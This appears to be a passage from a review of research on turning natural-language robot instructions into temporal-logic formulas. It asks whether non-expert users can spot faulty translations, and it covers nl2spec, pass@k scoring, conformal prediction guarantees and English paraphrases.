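*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system that shows the user translations of parts of an instruction. For the monument instruction, these might pair "take a picture" with photo and "stay there" with G monument3. The user can add, edit or delete pairs, and the model tries again until the user approves the formula. Cosler and colleagues argue that this is easier than rewriting the whole formula.

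Their user study did not test that claim on lay users. Five experts wrote 36 sentences that they expected to be hard for a model to translate, along with the correct formulas. The better of two models translated 16 of the sentences (44.4%) correctly before any human correction. Language models have improved a great deal since, so that figure is now mainly of historical interest.

Even with better models, each partial translation can be correct while the whole formula is wrong. The two pairs above fit both the intended formula and the generated one, because the formulas differ only in a bracket. A user can add a pair with explicit brackets, but has to notice the problem first.

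Cosler and colleagues seem to have missed a bracket themselves. One of the worked examples they give the model translates "Globally if a holds then c is true until b" as the first formula below:

```
Written            G a ⇒ c U b
Usual reading      (G a) ⇒ (c U b)
Apparently meant   G(a ⇒ c U b)
```

By the usual convention, G applies only to the a that follows it, so the written formula requires nothing unless a holds at every step. The example also includes correct explanations of each piece of the formula, so a lay user who read them would be unlikely to find the fault.

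In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) want people without training in temporal logic to be able to check the models' translations. They had six language models translate each of 15 requirements from software documents five times, which produced 450 formulas. Each model also wrote a short explanation linking phrases in the requirement to parts of the formula. Newcomb and Ochoa conclude that general-purpose models can perform well enough to be useful in practice.

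They evaluated the formulas by hand, using their own translations as a guide. This tests the models but not whether the explanations help non-specialists. They also discuss ltl2timeline, a tool that draws a formula as a timeline. It might help with the monument formulas, because a bar for "at monument 3" would start at the beginning of the run in one drawing and at the photograph in the other. An experiment would have to show whether lay users notice the difference.

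One of their measures, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k translations is correct. If two of a model's five translations of a requirement are correct, the scores are:

```
pass@1  =  2/5                       =  0.4
pass@3  =  1 − C(3,3)/C(5,3)
        =  1 − 1/10                  =  0.9
pass@5                               =  1
```

If two of five translations are correct, pass@1 is 0.4. There are C(5,3) = 10 ways to choose three of the five, and only one of them contains no correct translation, so pass@3 is 0.9. Pass@5 is 1, although the model has not changed. But users benefit from the extra translations only if they can recognise a correct one, and it is uncertain whether lay users can.

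Robotics researchers also let users inspect a robot's interpretation of their instructions. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) presents LIMP, a system that turns instructions into explicit task constraints and shows them before the robot acts. Quartey compares LIMP with other systems on how well they understand instructions and how often their plans succeed, but these comparisons don't measure users' ability to spot a bad interpretation.

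### An experiment with members of the public

In *Distill*, Li and Porfirio (2026) tested 61 people recruited online, but not on formulas. Participants described a task for a hospital robot in their own words and then built a list of steps. Software removed the steps the robot could work out for itself, such as walking to the medicine before picking it up, and participants could overrule these choices. They then marked whether they cared about each action or only its result, and whether the order mattered.

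The software removed steps with a fixed algorithm and used neither a language model nor temporal logic, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about lay users approving generated formulas.

Thirty participants had to get ibuprofen to the patient and the X-ray file to the doctor in intensive care. Of the 28 with usable data, 21 (75%) ended up with steps that achieved both goals, five with steps that achieved part of the task, and two with steps that achieved none of it. These numbers were the same before and after participants reviewed the software's version.

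The review gave users few ways to fix this. They could only keep or drop steps from their original list, so someone who had forgotten a delivery would have had to go back to an earlier screen to add it. The software also did not point out mistakes. Li and Porfirio call the benefit of the review "uncertain", but would keep it so that users stay in control.

Other parts of the process did shorten the robot's plans. Among the 21 successful participants, the average plan in a rearranged hospital fell from 25.1 steps to 17.8, mostly through the automatic removal of unnecessary steps. *Capturing and Shaping Human-Robot Intent Expression* (Li and Porfirio, 2026), a short companion paper, proposes that the robot should also convert the instruction into steps itself and confirm each decision with the user. That would be closer to the approval task in step 5 and would need its own test.

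### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses examples with known answers to decide how cautious a system should be about new ones. ConformalNL2LTL applies it while building a formula one symbol at a time. At each step, the software queries a language model ten times for the next symbol and counts the answers. It keeps every symbol whose count reaches a threshold, which is set using 200 instructions whose correct formulas are known.

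If only one symbol remains, the software uses it. If several remain, it consults a second model and keeps the symbols that both models support. If there is still more than one, it asks the user to choose. The user can also stop the translation if none of the options is right. The guarantee is:

```
P(formula means the same as the instruction)  ≥  1 − α
```

The operator sets α, and a value of 0.05 gives a target of 95%. Sundarsingh and colleagues tested the method on delivery and transport tasks like those used to set the threshold, and then on unfamiliar ones such as greeting people and exploring. They checked the formulas by hand.

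| Target | Correct, familiar tasks | Formulas needing the user, familiar tasks | Correct, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.4% | 0% | 79.5% |
| 97% | 96.8% | 2.5% | 80.5% |
| 99% | 99.2% | 4% | 84.5% |

The guarantee applies only when new instructions come from the same distribution as the examples, so the drop on unfamiliar tasks doesn't contradict it. But a hospital that gave its robot a new kind of job could not rely on the 99%.

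The guarantee also assumes a "benign user", who always picks the right symbol when it is among the options. In the monument example, the software might have built "F(monument3 ∧ photo" and then asked whether the next symbol should be ")" or "∧". Choosing the bracket produces the faulty formula. Sundarsingh and colleagues found that misplaced brackets caused most of the models' mistakes, so users could well face this kind of choice. They do not describe any lay participants making such choices.

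The second model limits how much users' mistakes can lower the success rate. Without it, 36.5% of formulas needed the user's help at the 99% target. If users chose wrongly for half of those formulas, the success rate could fall by up to 18 percentage points. With the second model, it would fall by at most two points, because users seldom have to choose.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *SCP-NL2TL*, take a different approach. Their software either accepts a finished formula or declines to give one. It has a language model translate the formula back into English, and another model judge whether the English matches the instruction. It combines this judgment with a measure of how often repeated translations agree. If new instructions are statistically like the examples used to set the threshold, the software guarantees that:

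```
P(formula accepted and wrong)  ≤  α
```

This guarantee limits wrong acceptances as a share of all instructions, including those the software declines, so the error rate among accepted formulas can be higher than α. With α at 0.10, the software accepted 34.7% of the STL translations, so the guarantee allows up to 0.10/0.347, or 29%, of the accepted formulas to be wrong. That is still better than the translator alone, which was wrong 42% to 55% of the time, depending on difficulty. But a user could easily take "accepted with a 10% risk limit" to mean that nine in ten accepted formulas are right.

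Wang and colleagues used an automatic checker to compare each formula with a reference formula from a benchmark. No user judged whether the formulas matched an intention.

### Correct translations of flawed instructions

Suppose a user gives the robot on the small map this instruction: "Stay more than one square from the opponent up to step 10, and reach the goal by step 30." Specification B from the worked example is a perfect translation. A conformal method would rightly count it as a success, although it lets the robot walk into the opponent after step 10. A guarantee that the formula matches the instruction doesn't protect against this, because the mistake is in the instruction itself.

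People's wording can also imply requirements they don't intend. In the set task in *Distill*, the two deliveries had no required order, yet 77% of participants used words such as "then", "next" or "after". A translator that took those words literally would forbid the robot from delivering the X-ray file first, even if it was nearer. However, at least one participant did want the patient's medicine delivered before any files, so the word "then" alone doesn't show whether the order matters to the user.

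Sometimes an instruction has two reasonable meanings. Wang and colleagues found 114 instructions in their benchmark that had conflicting reference formulas. A translator given only the words cannot get both meanings right. Sundarsingh and colleagues treated one reading of an ambiguous "while" as correct, and acknowledge that performance may suffer if the robot's user reads such instructions differently from the person who supplied the examples.

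### Does an English paraphrase make approval meaningful?

There are good reasons to show an English paraphrase to users who can't read LTL. A ward manager reading one could notice that the specification sends the robot to the wrong ward or leaves out a delivery. Users also know their own intentions, whereas participants in the STL experiments had to judge specifications against the rules of an unfamiliar game.

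But a paraphrase can be least helpful where the formula is most misleading. Software could reasonably describe the three monument formulas like this:

| Formula | Fluent paraphrase | What the formula requires |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted | The robot takes a picture at monument 3 and stays there. | It stays from the picture onwards. |
| Generated | The robot takes a picture at monument 3 and always stays there. | It is there from the very first step. |
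| Repaired | The robot takes a picture at monument 3 and eventually stays there. | It may leave after the picture, then return. |

All three paraphrases sound like the original instruction, so a busy user would probably approve any of them. A literal, line-by-line version would preserve the differences, but in the 2023 experiment literal English did not detectably raise accuracy, and participants tended to approve faulty specifications.

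A model's paraphrase of its formula can also repeat the user's instruction instead of describing what the formula means. This can happen in nl2spec and in Newcomb and Ochoa's study, where the model is given the instruction when it explains the formula. Wang and colleagues avoid this by giving only the formula to the model that translates it back into English.

The results are still mixed. When a model judged formulas by their paraphrases, it rated an incorrect STL formula as more suspicious than a correct one only 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. For SpaTiaL, a logic that also describes where objects are in relation to each other, it did so 87% of the time. A model that judged the formulas directly did about as well, with 63% and 89%, so the paraphrases gave no clear advantage. The results may differ for people, since a model can read LTL and most people can't, but the STL result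 shows that many faults are still not obvious after a formula is translated back into English.

More accurate translators won't necessarily make approval easier, because faults will be rarer among the formulas that people check. Suppose that a model translates 950 of 1,000 instructions correctly, and that users judge the formulas as well as the programmers in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues judged Python assertions:

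```
correct formulas rejected    26% of 950  ≈  247
wrong formulas caught        49% of 50   ≈   25
wrong formulas approved      51% of 50   ≈   25
```

Users would reject about ten good formulas for every faulty one they caught, and would still approve half the faulty ones. Many would probably stop checking.

A paraphrase can help users catch a wrong object or a missing task, provided that the software writes it from the formula alone. An example run is likely to work better for faults in structure. The software could show the robot taking the picture, leaving for an hour and returning, and ask the user whether that is acceptable. PICK uses this idea, showing people examples that some candidate formulas allow and others rule out.

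Translation software could use its own repeated attempts as the candidates, but those attempts may all contain the same mistake. In the STL tests by Wang and colleagues, 37.5% of translations were wrong even when the model's repeated attempts agreed.
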